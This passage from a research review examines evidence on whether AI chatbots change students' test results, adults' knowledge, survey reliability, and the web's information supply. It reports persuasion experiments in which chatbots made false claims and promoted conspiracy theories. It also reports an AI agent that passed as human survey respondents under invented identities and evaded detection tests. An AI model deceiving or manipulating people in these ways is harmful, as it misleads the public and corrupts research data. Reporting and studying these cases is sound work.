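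The study times and the test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can tell from these data whether the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. The Chinese study is stronger here because it followed the same students from homework to exam.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The company could benefit from evidence that supervised tests and interactive problems still work, but the study also suggests that ALEKS may now credit students with knowledge they don't have, which would not help sell it. Rismanchian and colleagues offer anonymised data on request, so others can repeat the analysis. Researchers studying later years will probably need a new comparison, since AI agents that can control a browser may be able to do the graph problems too.

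### PISA 2025

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it and published the 2025 results in September 2026. The OECD's *Executive Summary* gives these averages for its member countries:

| Subject | Average score in 2025 | Change since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 482 | −3 |
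| Reading | 461 | −14 |
| Mathematics | 463 | −9 |

All three averages are the lowest that PISA has recorded. Most students took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT's release, so the change since then could reflect chatbot use. But reading scores had been falling since about 2012, science scores had declined gradually over the past decade, and the sharp fall in mathematics began after 2018. If those trends had continued, scores would have been lower in 2025 even without chatbots. Scores also rose in some countries, including Türkiye, which gained 18 points in science, 16 in reading and 8 in mathematics.

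Of the students who took the entrance exams in the Chinese county in 2025, 78% used AI and lost about 7% on average, so the average mark for everyone fell by about 5.5%. That is roughly 0.2 SD in a single subject, or about 20 points on PISA's scale, where an SD is about 100 points. The actual falls in OECD countries were smaller, and chatbots can't be responsible for all of them unless the older trends had stopped. Either AI did less harm in OECD countries than in the Chinese county, or other changes raised scores and hid some of the harm. Students in OECD countries may also use AI less. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, only about one in five used it for schoolwork almost every day.

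In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students used chatbots at least once a week to help them learn, and they scored about as well in science as students who never did. But students who didn't use AI for specific tasks scored higher than those who did. For example, students who never or almost never had AI draft their writing assignments averaged 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so every day or almost every day, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

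The results, which The Star describes as some of the widest-ranging evidence yet that AI could be hurting children's learning, compare users and non-users at one moment. A gap between those groups can arise even if AI has no effect. Suppose a country has equal numbers of weak students, who average 430, and strong students, who average 530. If 30% of the weak students and 10% of the strong ones use AI every day, the daily users will average 455 and the others 486, a gap of 31 points, even though AI has not changed anybody's score.

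Similar scores do not show that AI is harmless either. If keen students are more likely to use a chatbot every week, they might have scored higher without it. In the Chinese county, the strongest third of students were slightly more likely than the weakest third to start using AI. So AI users can start out ahead of or behind other students, depending on the place and the kind of use.

Frequent users who had learned at school to judge the quality of AI output scored slightly higher than students who rarely or never used AI. But advantaged students were more likely to have had such lessons, which could account for some of the difference. The OECD (2026) advises students to use AI with care, for clear purposes and in moderation, but PISA data can't show that a student who followed this advice would learn more.

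Students also reported doing about 1.4 hours of homework a day in 2025, 11% less than in 2022. This drop fits the outsourcing explanation, because students may have been finishing homework faster with AI, but their teachers may also have been setting less.

PISA tests different students each time, so the next round will not by itself show whether AI use causes differences in scores. Countries could learn more by linking students' PISA results to their earlier school marks and comparing AI users with non-users who had been doing equally well a few years before. Differences in motivation or family life would remain, but this would remove much of the gap in the invented example.

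### Do students repeat chatbots' mistakes?

The published results from China, ALEKS and PISA show how many questions students got right. Researchers can't use these totals to distinguish students putting in less effort because they use chatbots from students picking up chatbots' errors. To tell the two apart, they need to check whether students' wrong answers match those that chatbots give.

They could start by putting old exam questions to the chatbots that students were using at the time and keeping the questions those chatbots got wrong. For each one, they would take the students who also answered wrongly and count how many gave the chatbot's answer. Some wrong answers tempt people and chatbots alike, so the count needs a baseline from students who did not use AI:

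excess match rate = match rate among AI users − match rate among non-users

Suppose 40% of non-users' wrong answers match the chatbot's, compared with 52% of AI users' wrong answers. The 12-percentage-point difference would suggest that some students had learned the chatbot's mistakes. If AI users got more questions wrong but their wrong answers matched the chatbot's no more often than non-users' did, the better explanation would be that chatbot use had displaced their own effort. The comparison should include only students with similar earlier marks, because weak and strong students tend to make different mistakes.

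The Chinese county would be a good place to try this. Strömberg and colleagues report only marks, but students submitted their homework digitally and teachers marked the exams on a digital platform, so the education authority may still have the answers. If it does, researchers could check whether mistakes in a student's homework reappeared in that student's exam. There should be enough mistakes to trace, since Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese models got about 10% of school practice questions wrong, and one in which Ernie Bot got 43% of college entrance exam questions wrong. Researchers can still run some of the older models, such as early versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, because the developers released them for download. Current models make fewer mistakes, so older records may be more useful than new ones.

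A matching mistake would not always identify its source, because different chatbots often choose the same wrong answer and a student could have copied it from a classmate. A match between homework and exam would be more convincing if the mistake was unusual, such as an invented date or a strange step in a calculation.

The ALEKS placement test could give a rougher indication. It records each response as correct, incorrect or "I don't know", but Rismanchian and colleagues analysed only whether responses were correct. If the fall in correct answers was matched mostly by a rise in "I don't know", students had probably failed to learn the method. A rise in incorrect answers would be harder to interpret, since it could reflect false beliefs or more guessing.

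PISA is less useful for measuring error uptake, although its reading test is relevant to whether students would notice a mistake. The share of students who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. These students may be more likely to accept a false statement, whether it comes from a chatbot, a newspaper or a textbook.

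## Is what the public knows and believes changing?

Adults don't take yearly exams, so there is no record of their knowledge comparable to years of school marks. The most direct way to create one would be to ask the same people the same factual questions every year, without letting them use a chatbot. Researchers would also need to log each person's chatbot use, to separate heavy users from people who rarely use chatbots, and save the answers chatbots were giving to those questions at the time. They could then check whether a false belief matched a chatbot's answers or more likely came from somewhere else.

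As of late 2026, no published study seems to combine all of this. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) notes a lack of public chat records linked to who the users were and what they learned. The nearest studies each have part of what is needed. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* links people's web-tracking data to their survey answers, so it doesn't rely on their memory of when they used ChatGPT, but its survey was written for another project, on political attitudes. *Living with AI Companions* questioned the same people twice, but about well-being. It admitted only people who had used the service for over a month, and about half had used it for more than a year, so it has no baseline from before they started. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly report on where people get their news and how much they trust it.

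### Chatbots as a source of news

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, mostly because of growth in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use did not rise in Britain or the United States, Press Gazette reports. Only 1% of people worldwide call AI their main source of news. So any effect on what whole countries know about current affairs is probably still small, though people also ask chatbots about health, law and many other subjects that the survey doesn't count as news.

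Among people extremely interested in news, 19% get some of it from chatbots, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. As with PISA, comparing users with non-users at a single point in time would therefore be misleading, and here it would probably make chatbots look better than they are.

In the report, 4% of everyone surveyed across 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so roughly four in nine chatbot news users say they regularly click through.

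What people say about checking AI output may not match what they do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they check it, for example against other online sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from 2025 and found that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The contrast with the survey answers is a good reason to log behaviour instead of asking about it, though people who click on a result aren't always checking the summary.

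### Do chatbots leave adults better or worse informed?

The best evidence on factual beliefs comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. The researchers asked 1,147 people in Britain to rate their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, half of them true and half false. They then randomly assigned each person to use either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) to research two of these topics, also chosen at random. Afterwards, each person rated the statements again.

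Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less on the topics they had researched. The average gain was 0.26 in the units of the statistical model. The chatbot group's gain was larger by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than the other group.

This is good evidence against a large harm, but it does not show that the two methods are equal. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference within ±0.05 as negligible, and they count their interval covering that whole range as evidence of equality. To establish equality, the interval would have to fit inside the range, but it is more than twice as wide. The gain from chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third smaller than the gain from search to about 50% larger.

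The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that chatbots left people better informed, which is true compared with what they believed before doing any research. In daily life, the benefit depends on what people would have done without a chatbot, because those who would have used a search engine would have learned about as much. The trial behind this claim tested people straight after their research, so it can't show what they remembered later.

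Chatbots were much less accurate when researchers told them to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain took part in experiments with 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The team used an LLM to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not.

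The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. When the team told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model and method that persuaded people most, a conversation contained about 22 factual claims, of which 29.7% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

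The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They measured how many false claims people saw and how their political opinions changed, but did not test whether people believed the individual false claims. A month later, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained. People don't usually talk to a chatbot that has been instructed to persuade them, but a company or government could give it such instructions without telling them.

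Chatbots can use the same abilities to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. A follow-up by the same researchers found that the effect depended on the model's use of facts and evidence. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalized replies from an LLM moved further towards the truth than a control group.

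Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it, depending on its instructions. When they told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. A trial's result therefore reflects the instructions as much as it reflects chatbots in general, so a panel would have to record what chatbots told people.

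### AI summaries in search results

Many people read AI-generated answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines put AI summaries on their results pages. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted people's attitudes in the direction of the summary's slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who knew less about an issue were swayed more by a summary that stressed benefits.

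Xu and colleagues measured attitudes, so their results don't show whether readers' beliefs became more or less accurate. A summary with no false statements could still be careless speech if it listed only benefits.

In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen gave 1,065 Americans an extension for their own browsers that recorded their Google searches for two weeks (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would have triggered a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks per search on ordinary results when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a reduction of 38%. A June revision of the paper puts the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

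People who lost the summaries were as satisfied with their searches as those who kept them, and most did not notice what the extension was doing. Hiding summaries is therefore promising for a longer trial, since people may tolerate it far better than METR's programmers tolerated working without AI. Agarwal and Sen studied traffic to publishers, so their results concern clicks and satisfaction. A future team could run the extension for a year and then give participants a factual quiz. That trial would test only one AI product, because people could still use chatbots.

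### How knowledge could rise now and suffer later

A 20-minute trial measures what people get from one session of research, while slow harm concerns what they still know after years of getting information this way. Suppose someone with a chatbot learns nine true things and one false thing about a new tax, and their score on a quiz that afternoon goes up. If they later forget most of the true details but remember the false one because it was the most surprising, they could end up worse informed than before. They might just as easily forget the false one first, but an immediate test can't show which will happen.

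Average scores can also hide shared errors. People who all ask the same chatbot could each make fewer mistakes but share the ones they make, so they would be less able to correct one another. Harm from displaced effort could take even longer to appear, because people may look things up quickly and accurately for years while getting worse at judging claims without a tool.

A delayed test and a proper comparison group would both help. *Althea* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking with 961 Americans, includes a follow-up to see whether effects last. However, the researchers had already recruited the other groups when they added the one that searched for information on its own. The comparison that matters most here, between AI help and ordinary search, is therefore not fully randomised.

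People who believe in slow harm should say what would change their minds, because otherwise they could dismiss any good result as too early. A panel study could provide strong evidence against the harm if it ran for several years and focused on questions that popular chatbots had answered wrongly. If chatbot users did no worse on these questions than similar non-users, and their wrong answers were no more likely to match the chatbots', then users would be picking up too few chatbot errors to matter much. The study would also count against displaced effort only if users were still as good as before at judging new claims without help. The researchers would need to announce beforehand how small a difference they would treat as harmless, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

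### What could a survey of 2,000 people detect?

Suppose some people wrongly believe that a common vaccine needs a booster every year. At the start, 10% of chatbot users and 10% of non-users believe this. Each year, 3% of users pick up the belief from a chatbot and 1% of users drop it, so the share of users who hold it rises by 2 percentage points. The share of non-users who hold it stays at 10%. A survey firm questions a new random sample of 2,000 people every year, and analysts use difference-in-differences to compare the change since the first year among users with the change among non-users.

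After three years, 16% of users hold the belief, a rise of 6 points relative to non-users. If half the sample use chatbots, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in that estimate) is:

√(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000 + 3 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points

The rise is then about three times the standard error, which gives an 85% chance of a statistically significant result. The table shows how this chance grows. It also shows how much longer the survey would take if only 10% of the sample were users, which is the share of people who get news from chatbots each week.

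| Years after the first survey | Users who hold the belief | Chance of detection with 1,000 users | Chance of detection with 200 users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| 3 | 16% | 85% | 40% |
| 4 | 18% | 97% | 61% |
| 5 | 20% | Over 99% | 78% |
| 6 | 22% | Over 99% | 89% |

The survey would have an 80% chance of detecting the error, the usual standard, after three years in the first case and six in the second. By then, a net 6% to 12% of all users would have been misled.

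Surveying the same people each year would detect a difference sooner. If nobody guessed, and 1% of non-users picked up the belief each year while 1% dropped it, a panel of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users would have a 74% chance of detecting the difference after one year. In practice, people guess and change their answers for no good reason, so the advantage would be smaller. Asking the same question every year may also prompt people to look up the answer.

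Choosing an error that nobody believes at the start would help more than enlarging the sample. After a year, about 20 of 1,000 users would believe it and no non-users would, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Even with only 200 users, four would be expected to believe it, compared with none of the 1,800 non-users. The best candidates are therefore strange, specific errors about recent events. The survey should let people answer in their own words, since some people will pick any option on a multiple-choice list.

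The same survey could also produce evidence against harm. If the shares had not moved after five years, the result with 1,000 users would have a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 points, which would rule out a net rise of more than about 0.7 points a year in that mistaken belief. Generalising to other beliefs would require many questions, and with 40 questions about two would show a significant difference by chance alone, so the analysts should name the mistaken beliefs they expect to spread before they see the answers.

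### Who is answering the survey?

All these calculations assume that people answer the survey questions themselves, from memory, but AI agents can now complete online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that gave itself an age, income, education and home state and kept its answers consistent with them. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

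Westwood also asked it to name the capitals of American states. It got 74.8% right overall, 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school, and 95.5% when playing someone with a postgraduate degree. Answers like these would distort a knowledge survey without looking odd. Suppose the share of people who answer a question correctly falls from 50% to 48% over several years, while agents that score 75% go from none of the sample to a tenth of it. The survey result would rise slightly, from 50% to 50.7% (0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 75%).

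Researchers dispute how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood showed only that an agent could finish a survey once someone gave it the link, which is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a survey platform for months. They distinguish both cases from people who use an LLM to help with a few answers. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise the company.

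Prolific also paid for a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, while chatbots the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people. Most of the flagged answers therefore probably came from older, cruder bots. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial interest and said outsiders could not check its detection tool.

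Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the most convincing estimates, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also tried their tests on 211 people in person, of whom 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in their answers. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. This cost protects surveys from people who want the payment, but not from a government or campaign that wants to change the result.

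Looking answers up is probably the greater danger for a knowledge survey. In *Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis*, 837 of 3,771 people gave written answers copied from online sources. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Rates may be lower for factual questions with short answers that take no effort to write, but those answers are also the easiest to look up.

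If people ask a chatbot during the survey, their scores partly measure the chatbot's accuracy. Public knowledge would seem to improve with every new model. If the chatbot still gave the error the researchers were looking for, they would count people who had only just read it as believing it.

Researchers could reduce the problem of people looking up answers to online surveys by recording when respondents leave the survey page and including a few questions that hardly anyone could answer from memory. But respondents can also ask a chatbot on a phone, which the survey page can't record. Interviewing a few hundred of the same people in person each year, with their phones put away, would show how far the online scores had drifted from what people knew.

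## Is the pool of public information becoming narrower or less reliable?

What people know depends partly on what they can find, so researchers also study the information supply, which includes web pages, newspapers, encyclopedias, forums and chatbots' answers. They can measure its volume (how much text there is, and whether people or LLMs wrote it), its range, its accuracy and its upkeep (whether people keep adding to it and correcting it). These can change separately. For example, an encyclopedia that suddenly lost a fifth of its readers would be just as accurate at first, but new errors might last longer because fewer people would see them.

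### Counting distinct claims

Epistemic diversity is a measure of range: the number and evenness of distinct claims that a source gives about a topic. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured it for LLMs in four steps:

1. They asked a model about a topic in 200 different ways, for example by requesting an essay.
2. They had an LLM break the replies into single claims.
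3. A program grouped the claims that meant the same thing, putting two together if each implied the other.
4. They took the share of claims in each group, *pᵢ*, and calculated the diversity *D*:

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

The part in brackets is the entropy of the claims, and ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. If a source gives ten claims equally often, the entropy is ln 10 and *D* is 10. If one claim accounts for 91% of the total and nine others for 1% each, the entropy is about 0.50 and *D* is only about 1.65, because a reader would nearly always get the same claim.

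A small sample from a diverse source can miss rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was and cut down the more complete ones before comparing the samples.

### Chatbots compared with a web search

The study drew wide attention in September 2026, when the University of Copenhagen publicised it. It covers 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, including GPT-5, and 155 topics. Thirty of the topics were general, such as nuclear weapons, and the rest were mostly historical events and public figures from 12 countries. The models' replies contained about 70 million claims. For comparison, Wright and colleagues analysed the top 40 Google results for each topic.

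Every model gave a narrower range of claims than the search results. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average *D* of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for search. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than search. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly says GPT-5 was 18.7% less diverse. The real gap may be larger, because the search samples were less complete than the models' samples.

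Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Retrieval (giving the model relevant web pages to use in its reply) raised the average *D* from about 940 to about 1,600. Both findings are evidence against a simple prediction that chatbots will keep getting narrower.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 219 higher and large ones about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so give more predictable answers.

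Retrieval helped more with American topics than with topics from most other countries, probably because the team searched Google from the United States. For five of the eight countries they checked, the models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one, and the reverse was not true for any of them. The questions were in English, which may explain part of this, but many people ask chatbots about other countries in English.

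### What a reader gets

The study measured something closer to what a large group of people could learn collectively than to what one person would learn. Nobody reads 200 chatbot replies on a topic, and few people read 40 web pages. Someone who searches may open one page and see fewer claims than a single chatbot reply would contain.

A group can learn less in total even when each of its members learns more. Suppose ten people each read a different web page with three claims, and none of the claims overlap. Each person learns three things, and the group learns 30. Now suppose ten other people ask a chatbot and all get the same five claims. Each of them learns more than any of the searchers, but the group learns only five things, and nobody in it would notice any narrowing.

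Searchers also tend to click on the same few results, so they probably see a narrower range than the 40 pages contain. To find out whether chatbots narrow what people learn, researchers would have to record what chatbot users and searchers read.

The measure has two other weaknesses. It counts false claims toward the range, so a set of web pages could score higher because it contained more mistakes. The grouping program also sometimes fails to match claims that mean the same thing. Wright and colleagues put the rate at about 14%. If it fails more often on web pages, where many authors word the same claim differently, some of the measured gap between search and chatbots comes from these errors.

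### How much of the web is AI-written?

The web pages that search engines and chatbots draw on increasingly contain AI text. Recent estimates of the share range from 9% to 50%, largely because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked at newly published English-language sites. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing firm Graphite, covers only new English articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell,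 Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) checked 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers.

| Study | What it counted | AI share | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, old and new | 24% | August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 10% | July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third | July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites | 35% | Mid-2025 |
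| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | 50% | Early 2026 |
| Russell and colleagues | New American newspaper articles, partly or fully AI-written | 9% | Summer 2025 |

The share is higher among new pages because many old ones predate ChatGPT. According to the Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so its "over a third" figure is less representative than its other one.

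Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Both can be true, because if half of new pages are AI-written, the overall share keeps rising as they are added to older pages with a lower AI share. That doesn't explain why the rise sped up, but Graphite counted only articles, and the AI share of other new pages may have risen later.

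Most of this text is on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to them and how important those sites are. In the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes many small businesses and personal sites. The two lowest tiers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth. The top tier has under 3% of the pages, but someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time there, so AI text probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what exists. The AI share was also much lower on government (.gov) and university (.edu) sites (about 6%) than on .com sites (29.5%).

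### Detector error at web scale

All of these figures depend on programs that estimate whether an LLM wrote a text. Researchers can correct for the programs' mistakes with the earlier formula for LLM-assisted papers, using *q* for the share of pages flagged, *h* for the false alarm rate and *m* for the share of AI pages caught.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and has a false alarm rate of 2%. The true share of AI pages is about 12% if the detector catches 71% of them, but about 24% if it catches only 36%. Visokay and colleagues measured both catch rates on the same non-English texts, 71% for a paid detector from the company Pangram and 36% for its free version.

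Visokay and colleagues had to use the free detector for most of their work, and set it to wrongly flag about 1% of human texts in benchmark tests. On real web pages from before 2022, when LLMs had written hardly any of the web, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These flags were almost certainly errors, because the paid detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from those years. Site templates seem to have triggered them. The researchers used the old pages to estimate a separate false alarm rate for each kind of page, which makes their study the most careful of the group.

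Their 17% estimate for pages without English is still less certain than the 32.8% estimate for English-only pages. The test texts came from 2023 models, and the team had no test texts for the languages of more than half of the non-English pages.

Even for English, their 32.8% is far above Pew's 10%, although both teams used Pangram's free detector on the same archive. Pew did not correct for missed pages, but if its detector caught about 73% of AI-written pages, the correction would raise the 10% only to about 13%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the teams' different thresholds for counting a page as AI-written. Pew counted pages with "significant" signs of AI authorship, and its detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021.

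There is no agreed line between AI text and human text tidied up with an LLM. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out that some benchmarks count human text as AI prose after a light LLM edit that typically changes 2% of the words, while Pangram requires heavier editing. Current detectors are very good on clear cases. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram 4.1 flagged none as AI and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. But on fresh news articles, LLMs used as detectors flagged 0.5% to 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. The true authorship of these articles is unknown, so we can't tell which detector was right.

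All five studies in the table used a Pangram detector, so a blind spot in Pangram's method could affect all of them. Some of the newspaper study's researchers also work for Pangram. Reassuringly, the two other detectors Graphite used, which came from different companies, showed a similar trend.

### Is AI text less accurate or less varied?

To test whether the rise in AI text was making the web less accurate, Dolezal and colleagues had people fact-check claims from sites published between August 2022 and May 2025. Months with more AI text did not have more false claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27), although most Americans in the team's survey believed that AI was making false information more common.

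This is weak evidence that accuracy held up. Fifty fact-checkers each assessed claims from five articles, which is at most 250 articles over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. With so few articles, the share of false claims would vary a lot by chance, and that variation could easily hide a modest decline in accuracy.

Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one "hallucinated" claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. Small local papers publish more AI articles than large ones, so some of the gap may be due to those papers having fewer editors. The articles also date from summer 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

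Even a gap that large would have a limited effect on newspapers as a whole, because only about 5% of articles were fully AI-generated. If 5% of the other articles had such errors, the AI-generated ones would raise the overall share from 5% to about 7%. A 2-point change would be hard to detect in a sample the size of Dolezal's, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Readers also have little chance of telling which articles to doubt, because only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed using AI.

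The evidence on whether public information is becoming narrower is a little stronger. Dolezal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar pairs of texts were. Texts from the same month were more similar in months with more AI text (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). AI texts were 33% more similar to one another than human texts were.

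The absolute difference was small, 0.070 compared with 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1. AI text may also be concentrated in a few kinds of site, such as marketing pages, which would make it more alike regardless of any effect of the LLM. And a comparison between months can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed steadily over the period. The team found no significant change in the variety of writing styles or in the number of links to other sites.

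### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Human page views on Wikipedia fell by about 8% in a year, according to October 2025 figures quoted by the Pew Research Center. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, attributes the decline to chatbots and AI search summaries. An essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites a 23% decline between 2022 and 2025 but questions whether AI is the main cause. It argues that younger people read fragments in feeds instead of searching for articles, and that AI has sped up a change already under way. The decline is harder to measure because bots produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, and any that the foundation mistakes for human views inflate the human count.

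*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the best estimate for one possible cause, the loss of website visits to AI search summaries. Google began showing its summaries to all American users in May 2024 but did not introduce them by default in the European Union until 2025. The paper compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. After the American launch, visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

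Only about 40% of the English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger than 5%. But the estimate assumes parallel trends, and if Americans took up chatbots faster than Germans and French people in 2024, some of the 5% was caused by chatbots instead of Google's summaries. The data also end in December 2024, before the summaries reached many more countries.

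Two further studies are consistent with chatbots replacing some visits to Wikipedia. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more views after ChatGPT's release than articles that did not. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports a slight fall in views of some scientific topics in late 2024, but does not settle whether the fall was connected to LLMs.

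Agarwal and Sen hid Google's summaries in an experiment and found a much larger effect on clicks to websites in general. The summaries reduced clicks by 38% on searches that would normally show one. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest several reasons for the difference, including that the experiment's volunteers were unusually active searchers and that other publishers may lose more than Wikipedia does.

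A service that summarises other people's work does not always take away their readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies showing that publishers in Spain lost traffic when Google News, which shows headlines and links, shut down there. They also cite a study in which Reddit communities received more comments after Google introduced its summaries, possibly because the summaries often link to Reddit.

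### Who keeps the information up to date?

These falls in visits could make Wikipedia harder to maintain, because people usually read it before they start editing it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) said that the drop in readers was already affecting new accounts and contributions. The falls don't show that Wikipedia has become less accurate, and a reader who gets a correct summary of an article is not immediately worse off.

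There is little independent evidence of this. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* found signs that articles resembling ChatGPT's output were also getting fewer edits, especially new articles, but the result was inconclusive. Upkeep was already far from perfect before chatbots. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites an analysis in which half of all Wikipedia articles showed no long-term improvement in quality. Tracking how long errors stay in articles would be a more direct measure. In the earlier equation for the stock of errors, a lack of editors would lower *c*, the fraction of errors that people correct each day, even if nobody added errors any faster.

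Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to a study cited in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026). The paper's own results rule out a decline larger than 3.4% in Reddit's communities for factual questions. Another study found a fall of 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities, so the effect seems to depend on what people ask about.

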